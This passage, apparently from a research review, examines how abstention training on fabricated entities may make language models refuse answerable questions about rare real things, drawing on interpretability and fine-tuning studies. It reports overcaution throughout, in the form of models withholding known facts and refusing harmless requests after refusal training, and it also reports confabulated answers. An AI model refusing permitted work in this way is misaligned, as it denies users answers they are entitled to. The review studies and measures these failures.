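Refusals can also spread to a familiar subject when a user mentions it alongside an unfamiliar one. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, examined models that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then been trained to stop answering about some of them. When a prompt asked about one author of each kind, a model trained to prefer refusals replied to the whole prompt with "I'm not sure I can help with that," withholding an answer it was supposed to keep. The model had learned about both authors, so it did not refuse out of ignorance. People often ask about several things at once,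 though, and a developer who tests only one name at a time could easily miss this problem.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to abstain on fabricated entities alone and then tested it on matched rare real ones. The closest experiment is in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes how Microsoft trained its small model phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer. The developers ran the model several times on each of a set of trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. They also had GPT-4o turn each question into a "bogus" version that sounded plausible but had no known answer. For example, a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic could become one about Edgar Greenwood, or one about how many times Earhart crossed the English Channel.

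In supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 learned to answer questions it usually got right and to refuse all bogus questions and those it usually got wrong. The developers then used preference training, which makes one response more likely relative to another. They ranked correct answers above refusals on questions the model sometimes got right, and refusals above wrong answers on questions it sometimes got wrong. The same question could appear in both comparisons, so this data, unlike questions about fabricated entities, covers subjects the model partly knows.

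The developers tested the result on SimpleQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and found that phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer of them over the course of its later training. They argue that the model behaves better as a result, even though its benchmark score fell below that of the pretrained version. The score is

F1 = 2*c* / (1 + *a*)

where *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* the share attempted. The final model scored 3.0%. Since *a* can't exceed 1, it answered at most 3% of the questions correctly, while the report says that small models like phi-4 can answer 5% to 10%. The training therefore probably removed a substantial share of the correct answers, although some of those would have been lucky guesses.

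This shows that a training set containing fabricated entities can increase abstention on obscure real facts. The fabricated entities may not be responsible, because the training set also included refusals to real questions, which resemble the test much more closely, and the report doesn't separate their effects. The report also notes that phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when a user asks "Who is X?" about a plausible human name. Training on trivia questions about people like Edgar Greenwood evidently didn't teach it to abstain on every question about an unknown person.

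*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that abstention on invented names carries over reliably. The researchers ran *HalluLens*, which includes brainstormed names, mixed names and short Wikipedia questions, on two generations of the open Apertus models.

| | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on brainstormed names | 27.0% | 87.1% | 61.5% | 87.9% |
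| Abstained on mixed names | 18.5% | 38.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% |
| Refused short questions about real subjects | 9.4% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Answered them correctly | 18.8% | 15.2% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| Answered them wrongly | 71.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

In the smaller model, abstention on brainstormed names more than tripled, while refusals on the real questions rose by only 4 percentage points. Correct answers to the real questions fell by nearly 4 points and wrong answers hardly changed, so on balance the extra refusals replaced correct answers. In the larger model, abstention on brainstormed names rose by 26 points, but refusals on the real questions fell slightly and wrong answers became more common.

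The two generations differ in pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training, so comparing them can't show what caused the changes or what training on fabricated entities would do. It does show that a model can become much better at declining to describe invented things without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know about real ones. A developer who tested only brainstormed names would have concluded that both models had improved greatly. The form of the request also matters, since the smaller model's abstention rate on long-form questions rose from 1.9% to 27.1%.

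Some developers avoid invented names. The abstention data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, consists of questions generated from real public documents. The models are trained to answer "I don't know" when the answer, such as a product's calorie count or a current statistic, depends on a particular source or date. As with invented names, these labels don't depend on what the model knows, so it could learn to refuse every question about calories, including those it can answer.

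A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers would train one copy of a model to abstain on fabricated entities and another to abstain on real questions it can't answer, adding the same known facts to both training sets. They would then ask both copies the same kinds of question about famous, rare and fabricated things. They would also need to check beforehand which questions about rare things the original model could answer, which PhantomBench did not do when it compared rare and invented concepts.

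The questions could follow those in Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Naboulsi asked models for citations to well-known works, to obscure works with between 2 and 49 citations, and to works that don't exist, with 100 questions of each kind in law, science and medicine. To make sure a work did not exist, Naboulsi searched four databases for nearly identical titles, then rejected any candidate whose meaning was too close to that of a real work. This screening would also exclude near-duplicates such as PhantomBench's "constantflow element". The open models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it, so any abstention that training added would be easy to see.

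Rare entities also differ in how much a model has seen of them. *It's All Training* (2026) tests a model trained entirely on synthetic text, which its developers generated from a set of articles. The study selected 600 real subjects from outside those articles and matched their page views to those of 500 subjects inside them. The model abstained on 59% of the outside subjects whose names appeared in its training text, and more often on those whose names did not. Even a passing mention was associated with less abstention, although the researchers note that the mentioned subjects were also more familiar in general. A test of fabricated-entity training should therefore report results separately for subjects absent from the training text, those mentioned only in passing, and those the model has learned something about. An average over all three could hide that a model abstains correctly on the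 first group, makes up answers about the second and refuses questions it could answer about the third.

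## The signal inside a model that a name is familiar

A model's internal activity differs between names that appeared often in its training text and names that did not, even though the model keeps no record of that text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that a simple classifier using this activity could predict whether an entity occurred in the pretraining text, most accurately from layers just before the middle of the network. If abstention training ties "I don't know" to this familiarity signal, that could explain how refusals learned from questions about obscure people spread to questions the model can answer.

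### Splitting activity into features

At each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers (2,048 of them in the small model Qwen3-1.7B). The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

x ≈ b + Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>(x) · d<sub>j</sub>

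Here x is the list, d<sub>j</sub> is the fixed pattern of feature *j*, a<sub>j</sub>(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder both for errors in the sum and for using many features, so nearly all the a's are zero. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used an autoencoder that describes each state of Qwen3-1.7B with 50 features out of 32,768. These descriptions captured only about half of the variation in the model's states.

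Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. To test its effects, they can then strengthen the feature by adding a multiple of d<sub>j</sub> to x while the model runs, or remove it by changing the weights so that no part of the model can write that pattern.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

*Do I Know This Entity?* used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the base version, which had only been pretrained, to complete facts about real basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the entities in between. For each feature they calculated

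s<sub>j</sub> = f<sub>j</sub>(known) − f<sub>j</sub>(unknown)

where f<sub>j</sub> is the share of entities on which the feature is active at the last token of the name. They picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it had to work for all of them. Reversing the subtraction gave the best feature for unknown entities.

The known-entity feature responds to LeBron James, San Francisco and the film "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature responds to "20 Angry Men" and to Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The researchers found the unknown-entity feature using only real entities, so it covers both obscure real things and invented ones. It also responds to "Michael Joordan", which suggests a model relying on it might abstain because of a typo.

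The researchers then asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them without intervention. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature from the weights greatly reduced its refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

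The base model already had these features before it was trained to refuse. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning probably repurposed an existing mechanism. Training on fabricated names could easily do the same, since the unknown-entity feature already exists and predicts the abstention label well.

Strengthening that feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, especially in the parts of the model that retrieve facts about it. If abstention training makes the feature more active, it might therefore make the model worse at recalling facts as well as more likely to abstain.

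The strengthening was about twice the size of the model's normal activity, so it shows what the feature can do, but the removal experiment is better evidence of how much the model ordinarily relies on it. The researchers had dropped entities about which the model got exactly one fact right, so neither experiment covers them. Over-refusal and missed abstention are probably hardest to avoid on questions about such partly known entities.

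### When declining is the default

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how features strengthen and suppress one another on particular prompts. Any question from a user activates features that lead the model to decline, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. Features for familiar names and topics suppress the features that lead it to decline. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it could find no record of Michael Batkin when asked the same question about him. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

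The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Recognising his name was apparently enough to make the model answer. The recognition features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

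This account is based on a handful of prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features alone also did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so they are only part of the mechanism.

Other models answer by default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 402 wrongly and declined only 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ends, and nearly every such question named a year, so the date seems to have triggered the refusals. Kazei found several features in the model that marked an upcoming refusal, but none that marked a made-up answer. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 and Claude as models that decline by default, and suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after pretraining.

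The effect of training on fabricated entities may therefore depend on the starting model. If a model already declines unless it recognises the name, more examples of declining could make it require stronger recognition before it answers. A model that answers by default has to learn to abstain when a name is unfamiliar, and it may instead learn to abstain in response to some other property of the examples.

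### How abstention interacts with safety training

Models refuse harmful requests as well as questions they lack the knowledge to answer, and the two kinds of refusal share much of their internal mechanism. Son, Kim and colleagues compared them in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), using 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number and another for a real person's private number, each paired with a similar prompt that the model could answer. Subtracting the model's activity on the answerable prompt from its activity on the refused one gives a direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. They diverged mainly in the final layers, which seem to determine the reason the model gives for refusing.

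The researchers fine-tuned some of these models for both kinds of refusal and compared different training orders. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column covers harmless requests that a cautious model may mistake for dangerous ones.

| Refusal training | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA refused | School mathematics | General exam | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
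| None added | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 65.5% | 62.9% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 42.3% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 50.3% | 57.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 66.6% | 61.8% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 35.3% | 46.6% | 74.8% |
| Both mixed together | 37.9% | 14.2% | 47.9% | 52.3% | 55.4% | 16.0% |

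Per 100 trivia questions, training on knowledge refusals alone removed 11.0 wrong answers and 11.5 correct ones. Adding safety training afterwards gave a better ratio, with 7.7 wrong answers and 5.6 correct ones removed. Putting safety training first removed 11.5 wrong answers and 20.9 correct ones, and nearly halved the model's mathematics score. Order mattered about as much in Gemma 2 9B, which answered 67.5% of the trivia questions correctly when knowledge training came first and 43.6% when it came second. It mattered less in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the scores were 44.8% and 41.1%.

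Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses responses broadly, so knowledge training that comes after it cannot be selective. Alternatively, the safety data may undo some excess refusals when it comes last, because it also teaches the model to answer harmless requests. That would explain the results on harmless requests better than those on trivia, because Llama also gave many fewer correct answers after safety training alone.

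Training on knowledge refusals also more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests and raised Qwen's from 35% to 55%, though Gemma's fell from 83% to 69%. These results do not measure the effect of fabricated names, because the fictional names were in the prompts for the internal analysis, while the fine-tuning used an existing refusal-tuning method called CRaFT. The results still give developers a reason to look for over-refusal well beyond factual questions, and to test again after every later stage of training.

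### The familiarity hypothesis

Together, these mechanisms suggest how training on fabricated entities could go wrong:

1. Made-up names produce a weak familiarity signal.
2. Training teaches the model to abstain when the signal is weak.
3. Rare real names also produce a weak signal.
4. The model therefore withholds facts it holds about rare entities.
5. Famous names produce a strong signal, so the model keeps answering questions about them even when it lacks the fact.

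Nobody appears to have tested the whole chain by training a model on fabricated names and measuring the signal before and after. Experiments on finished models support steps 1, 3 and 5 fairly well, but leave much more doubt about steps 2 and 4.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, using four sizes of the Polish model Bielik. The main measure was how concentrated the model's activity was at the end of the question, before it answered. For athletes, this measure ranked a random famous name as more familiar than a random invented one 95% to 98% of the time, and more familiar than a random obscure one 97% to 100% of the time. It distinguished obscure from invented names only 70% to 82% of the time. Chance is 50%, but choosing the best layer can raise even a meaningless measure to about 70%.

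These models represent obscure and invented names similarly but not identically. A trained classifier told them apart 82% to 91% of the time, so a model could probably learn to separate them during fine-tuning too. Abstention trained on invented names would then not carry over to obscure real ones.

The resemblance also varies between models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka's follow-up, trained a classifier to separate popular Polish names from invented ones. In the largest Bielik model, the classifier's score rose steadily with the popularity of real names, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation was only 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 in Qwen3-14B, although the classifier still separated real names from invented ones. If a model learned to abstain based on a signal like the one in Gemma or Qwen, the training might hardly affect rare real names.

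Some made-up names also seem familiar to models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of the invented names. These replies make it doubtful that every fabricated training example would produce a weak signal, though they don't measure the models' internal activity.

Kang and colleagues showed that training on real questions can link abstention to unfamiliarity. No one has tested whether fabricated names produce the same link, but it exists in some finished models. Gemma-4-12B declined 24% of questions about famous athletes and 73% of those about obscure or invented ones. When Brzezinka pushed the model's internal activity towards "unfamiliar", it declined every question about the famous athletes. Pushing the other way eliminated refusals about the obscure and invented athletes, and the model wrote fluent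 invented biographies instead.

The signal alone does not produce abstention. The Bielik models' internal activity distinguished famous athletes from obscure or invented ones almost perfectly, yet the models declined only 2 of 2,520 requests about athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. Abstention also depends on the type of subject. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities.

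**Step 4, withholding known facts,** would do the most harm and has the least direct evidence. Gemma-4-12B declined to describe 7 of the 42 famous athletes in all five attempts, and these 7 mostly had a weaker familiarity signal. Brzezinka did not check whether the model could have described them correctly. After training on obscure people, Llama refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. This also fits the hypothesis, but that experiment did not measure familiarity.

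One way to find facts that a model withholds is to suppress refusal and check its answers. Kazei did this for 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had declined to answer, and the model got only about two right. The questions concerned events after its training data ended, so it probably had little knowledge to uncover. The same test would be much more informative on questions about rare entities, after abstention training.

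**Step 5: answering about famous names.** Models also make mistakes like the one in the Karpathy example about other famous people. The largest Bielik model described only 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the smallest described none. When omissions and cut-off answers were tolerated, these counts rose to 33 and 6. Yet even the smallest model's internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. The models typically credited the right person with invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

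Confidence doesn't reliably expose such errors. In multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the name they chose, while their accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The size of that fall presumably depends on which wrong options the researchers offered, but confidence should have fallen too.

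### Telling familiarity from knowledge

A developer could reply that abstaining on unfamiliar names is sensible because models usually know less about them, and on average the evidence supports this. The largest Bielik model was right in 6% of its answers about the least popular tenth of Polish subjects and 68% of those about the most popular tenth. Abstaining on the least popular tenth would therefore prevent 94 wrong answers for every 6 correct ones lost. In both models where Brzezinka checked this, familiarity also helped predict errors after accounting for popularity and type of subject. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found high refusal rates for groups of people that models seldom recognised and almost no refusals for groups they always recognised, although some models never refused.

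Abstaining on unfamiliar names becomes a worse trade-off as models learn more about obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models already hold many obscure facts that they recall only after reasoning. Abstaining as soon as a name registers as unfamiliar would lose these facts. This would mainly hurt people with specialised or local questions, who may have few other sources.

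In a training set of fabricated names and well-known facts, familiarity and knowledge predict the same label for every example, so adding more examples of the same kind will not teach a model the difference. The model needs examples in which the two disagree, such as questions it cannot answer about famous entities and questions it can answer about rare ones.

The same contrast would make a good test. Researchers could match rare entities by the strength of their familiarity signal, then compare how often the trained model abstains on questions it could answer before training and on questions it could not. If the rates are equal, the model is responding to familiarity. Forcing an answer to each refused question, as in the second pass of *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, would show how many the model can still answer correctly.

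It is less clear whether models have a good internal signal of knowledge that abstention could rely on. *Do I Know This Entity?* found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain things. Among questions the model answered, the feature distinguished correct answers from wrong ones 73% of the time, which is useful but far weaker than the familiarity signal. Brzezinka's attempts to do the same for famous athletes gave inconsistent results.

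Kazei found a stronger signal in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3-1.7B. On questions about entities of varying popularity, a classifier reading Llama's activity predicted whether its answers were correct 25 percentage points better than a classifier using only the question. For Qwen, the gain was 4 points. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, while Qwen3's documentation describes nothing similar. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint that training on a model's own mistakes helps it develop a signal of what it knows. Training on fabricated names may not have this benefit, because it doesn't use the model's mistakes about real things.

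## Surface cues that give fabricated questions away

Even if a model has an internal signal of what it knows, abstention training may not teach the model to use it, because the wording of a fabricated question can reveal that the model should decline. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as real use. For abstention, the standard benchmark would be held-out questions about names fabricated in the same way as the training names, and the harder condition would be a question about a real thing the model knows nothing about.

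Suppose 90% of the fabricated names contain a visibly spliced word, but only 2% of rare real names do. A model that abstains only when a name contains such a word declines 90% of the held-out fabricated questions, which looks like success. But given 1,000 questions about rare real entities that it can't answer correctly, it declines about 20 and makes up answers to the other 980 or so.

The model will probably learn whichever rule is easiest. Gemma 2's feature for unknown entities suggests that familiarity with an entity may be as easy to use as the spelling of its name, so the model won't necessarily learn the spelling rule.

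### Cues in the names and in the questions

Real names can have the same odd features as fabricated ones, so a model that relies on those features will also decline some questions it can answer.

| Cue | Fabricated name | Real name with the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Spliced spelling | Bergadena | Calexico, a Californian town on the Mexican border |
| Unusual tokens | Airsicol | Idarucizumab, a medicine |
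| Odd combination of words | Hama Battle of Fort | Neutral Milk Hotel, an American rock band |
| Repeated frame | Methods in Intelligent Human | *Methods in Enzymology*, a series of scientific books |

Tokenization can give a fabricated question away because models usually split unfamiliar strings into more and shorter tokens than they do common words. Question frames can also be a cue if the same few openings recur throughout the fabricated set. Jung and Gonen limited this in PhantomBench by using each frame at most 20 times.

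The wording around a name can give away even more than the name itself, especially if the real and fabricated questions come from different sources. Suppose a developer takes fabricated questions from PhantomBench and answerable ones from a trivia collection. One training example might be "Where did the event 'Hama Battle of Fort' happen?" with the target "I don't know", and another "Who lost the Battle of Hastings?" with the target "Harold". The model can tell these apart by the quotation marks, the phrase "the event" or the garbled word order, without using anything it knows about battles.

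A better-matched pair would be "Which country is Bergadena located in?" and "Which country is Calexico located in?" The questions differ only in the place name, and both names are blends. Calexico, for example, combines "California" and "Mexico". To get both right, the model has to use what it learned about Calexico in training, or at least the fact that the name appeared there.

### When the cue is an instruction

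In one case, trained abstention depended on an instruction in the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) describes training small models on trivia and on mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. For these short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer nothing. In a side experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. The researchers then removed the instruction from every test prompt, and accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero.

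Removing the instruction didn't change the model's weights or make the questions harder to recognise as unanswerable. The model had therefore learned to refuse when told it could refuse, rather than whenever it couldn't answer. This is surprising because half of its training prompts had no instruction either.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model produces. Before training, Qwen3-4B, one of the two models in the paper, recognised only 5.5% of the unsolvable mathematics problems. If a model almost never refuses without being told to, the reward has few refusals to strengthen. Supervised fine-tuning wouldn't have this problem, because it supplies the refusal as a target. The paper also doesn't report how refusals were scored in the half without the instruction. If they earned no credit, the model had no incentive to refuse there.

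The result doesn't show that spelling is a cue, because the researchers did not vary how names looked and the side experiment did not compare real names with invented ones. A developer would also normally want a model to follow an explicit instruction, whereas the word "Bergadena" contains no instruction to abstain. Testing under different prompts is still necessary, because a model trained on fabricated questions under one fixed system prompt might stop abstaining when a customer writes a different one.

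Other work shows that prompts change how often models abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets, found that a carefully written system prompt can increase abstention, but suggests that reliable abstention will require deeper reasoning about the evidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option leads models to abstain on problems they can solve.

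Trained abstention can still carry over to new questions. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3 models for ten steps on a single unanswerable mathematics problem and reports that this changed when they abstain. One problem can hardly teach a model much about what it doesn't know, so the training presumably brought out an existing ability. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a model with 3 billion parameters, which then refused more unanswerable questions on two benchmarks it had not seen in training.

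There are two reasons to discount the second result. First, it was strongest on SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions are philosophical or subjective, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that a model needs only reading comprehension to recognise these questions, because their labels don't depend on what it knows. Second, *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Abstain-R1 and two other models trained to abstain. Each abstained correctly more often than the model it came from but attempted fewer of the questions it should have answered, and none clearly avoided the trade-off seen in other models. Much of the abstention that carried over may therefore have been a general readiness to abstain.

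### Lessons from unanswerable reading questions

Researchers faced a similar problem earlier in reading comprehension, where a model must answer from a given passage or report that the passage contains no answer. They also had to choose between easily produced artificial examples and realistic ones. Their results apply to fabricated entities only by analogy, because reading comprehension models judge a passage instead of their own memory.

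In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) built SQuAD 2.0 to remove two cues that let a model dismiss unanswerable questions. Some such questions share few words with the passage, and others ask for a type of answer, such as a company, that the passage doesn't mention. They paid people to write 53,775 unanswerable questions that were relevant to a passage containing a plausible wrong answer. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the passage leaves unnamed, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the passage mentions later.

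"Know What You Don't Know: Unanswerable Questions for SQuAD" compared the human-written unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 with two program-generated kinds, training and testing models separately on each. The best model scored 67.6 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0. It scored 83.0 when the program paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when the program edited real questions by swapping names and numbers or replacing words with their antonyms. Questions made by simple rules were evidently much easier to spot, so questions about names fabricated by recombining pieces of real ones may be too.

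Later studies tested whether models trained on one kind of unanswerable question could recognise other kinds. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, trained the language model BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on simple questions about single sentences. In the easier set, the sentence contained nothing of the type the question asked for. For example, "When was the arrest?" was paired with "He was arrested for his crimes." In the harder set, the sentence contained a misleading candidate answer. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, first trained a larger model, T5-XL, on answerable questions and on questions paired with random excerpts. They then had ChatGPT write excerpts that were related to the question or mentioned its answer, but did not answer it.

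| Unanswerable questions in training | Unanswerable questions in the test | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Sentence with a misleading candidate | 20.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Sentence with no candidate | 28.5% |
| Random excerpts | Random excerpts | 98.0% |
| Random excerpts | Excerpts related to the question | 1.1% |
| Random excerpts | Excerpts that mention the answer | 68.1% |
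| Random excerpts and SQuAD 2.0 | Random excerpts | 98.3% |
| Random excerpts and SQuAD 2.0 | Excerpts related to the question | 99.9% |
| Random excerpts and SQuAD 2.0 | Excerpts that mention the answer | 100.0% |

The fall from 98.0% to 1.1% suggests that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to abstain when the excerpt was off topic. An excerpt about the actor who played King Joffrey therefore made it answer, even though the excerpt didn't name the actor. A developer who tested the model only on random excerpts would have thought the problem was solved.

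Realistic examples alone were not enough either. The model that Sulem and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0 usually answered even when the sentence it was given contained no possible answer. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were all designed to come with a plausible wrong answer, so the model probably had little practice with this easier case. Abstention rose to 75.6% on the easier set and 46.4% on the harder one when Sulem and colleagues first trained the model on pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Scores on answerable questions also rose, from 62.4 to 71.7, so the model had not simply become more willing to abstain. The gains in abstention were much smaller when the labels only separated contradictions from everything else, so the pairs labelled as neither seem to have mattered most.

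The near-perfect scores for the combined training set suggest that developers should mix several kinds of unanswerable question. But Abdumalikov and colleagues measured abstention only on unanswerable questions, so their test could not detect over-refusal.

SQuAD 2.0 also contained an unintended cue, although careful writing had removed the obvious ones. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) took answerable questions and added a sentence to each passage, repeating the question's wording with "not" inserted. For example, one question asked which choice is typically left independent, and the added sentence described another choice as "not independent". The correct answer was still in the passage, but the scores of three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points. The models switched from a correct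 answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of the questions. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to find the sentence most like the question and use that sentence alone to judge whether the question was answerable.

### Tests that would expose a shortcut

Testing on held-out names generated the same way as the training names can't reveal whether the model learned a shortcut, because both sets contain the same cues. A useful test needs names for which the rules the model might have learned would lead to different behaviour.

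| Test question | If the model abstains when it lacks the fact | If it abstains when the name is unfamiliar | If it abstains when the name looks made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented thing with an ordinary name | Abstains | Abstains | Guesses |
| Real thing named after training ended | Abstains | Abstains | Guesses |
| Rare real thing with an ordinary name, fact known | Answers | Abstains | Answers |
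| Real thing with a spliced name, fact known | Answers | Depends on the name | Abstains |
| Famous name, misspelt | Answers | May abstain | Abstains |
| Real name from a thinly documented language, fact known | Answers | Often abstains | Often abstains |

Before training the language model, a developer can check the data for surface cues by testing whether a small classifier can tell fabricated names from rare real ones, using the names alone. Seo and colleagues ran a similar test with a text encoder of 22.7 million parameters, which predicted from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. It scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, where 0.5 is chance. On the dataset where it scored 0.83, its score fell to 0.58 when the training and test questions came from different subject areas. A classifier that used Llama's internal activity also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70, because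 much of what looked like self-knowledge was information about which subjects Llama was good at.

For fabricated names, a score near 0.5 would mean that the classifier found no usable cue. A high score would show that a cue exists, but not that the language model relies on it. To test for that, the developer could take questions about real entities that the model answered equally well before training, and check whether it now abstains more often on those whose names the classifier mislabels as fabricated. The developer should also run the classifier on the questions with the names blanked out, since any success there would suggest that the templates or sources contain cues.

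Each fabricated name needs a rare real partner with similar spelling, length, word structure and number of tokens. The questions about the real names should include some the model could answer before training and some it couldn't. If the model abstains on both kinds of question at the same high rate as on the fabricated names, it may be responding to the names' spelling or to their unfamiliarity. Adding equally rare names with ordinary spelling would separate those two explanations.

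A tester can ask about things named after the model's training ended, such as a recently founded company or a newly discovered species. The model has nothing to recall about them, but their names come from the real world rather than from the developer's method of inventing names. The questions shouldn't mention dates, because a year may itself trigger refusals, as in Kazei's experiment. The tester should also check that nothing well known had the same name earlier.

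When a user misspells a famous name, a helpful model corrects the spelling and answers, while a model that has learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of fabrication abstains. Jung and Gonen found that models sometimes silently replace an invented name with a similar real one, as when "deathinducing excitation" becomes "death-inducing signaling complex". This helps if the user has made a typing error but is misleading if the thing doesn't exist, so testers should record whether the model mentions the correction. A model that stops making these replacements after training may do better on fabricated names but worse on misspelt real ones.

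Testing names from thinly documented languages matters for fairness. A real village or surname from such a language may combine unusual tokens with a weak familiarity signal, so speakers of that language could see more over-refusal than English speakers asking about equally well-known facts. Jung and Gonen report results by subject area, not by the language or origin of a name, so PhantomBench doesn't show whether this happens. They suggest, but did not test, that chat products may abstain more when they search the web in languages other than English, because the search may miss real things. That concern is about search results, not spelling. A fair comparison would match names by how often the model answered questions about them correctly before abstention training, so that a difference in knowledge doesn't look like a bias against certain names.

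### Obvious and realistic fakes

Making the fabricated names more realistic removes cues, but it also makes them more similar to the real names that the model should still answer questions about. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, realistic place names damaged knowledge of real places far more than random identifiers did, though the training targets were countries rather than "I don't know".

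Tran and colleagues did train models to abstain, so their reading experiments are more relevant. The table shows scores on ordinary answerable questions, with no added sentences.

| Model | Trained without unanswerable questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 | 78.4 | 88.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |

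Training on realistic unanswerable questions lowered models' scores by 6 to 10 points on questions that did have answers. The loss disappeared when the researchers blocked the "unanswerable" response, so the models could still find the answers but were responding "unanswerable" instead. The study did not train a model on obvious unanswerable questions for comparison, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the questions' realism and how much from learning to abstain at all.

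Obvious fakes are safer in this respect, but models probably learn less from them. Jung and Gonen tested seven open models and found slightly more hallucination on invented names that another language model rated as more probable, or that were closer to the real names they came from. The rank correlations were only about 0.2, but they suggest that models already abstain slightly more often on clumsy names, so abstention training is most needed for the names closest to real ones.

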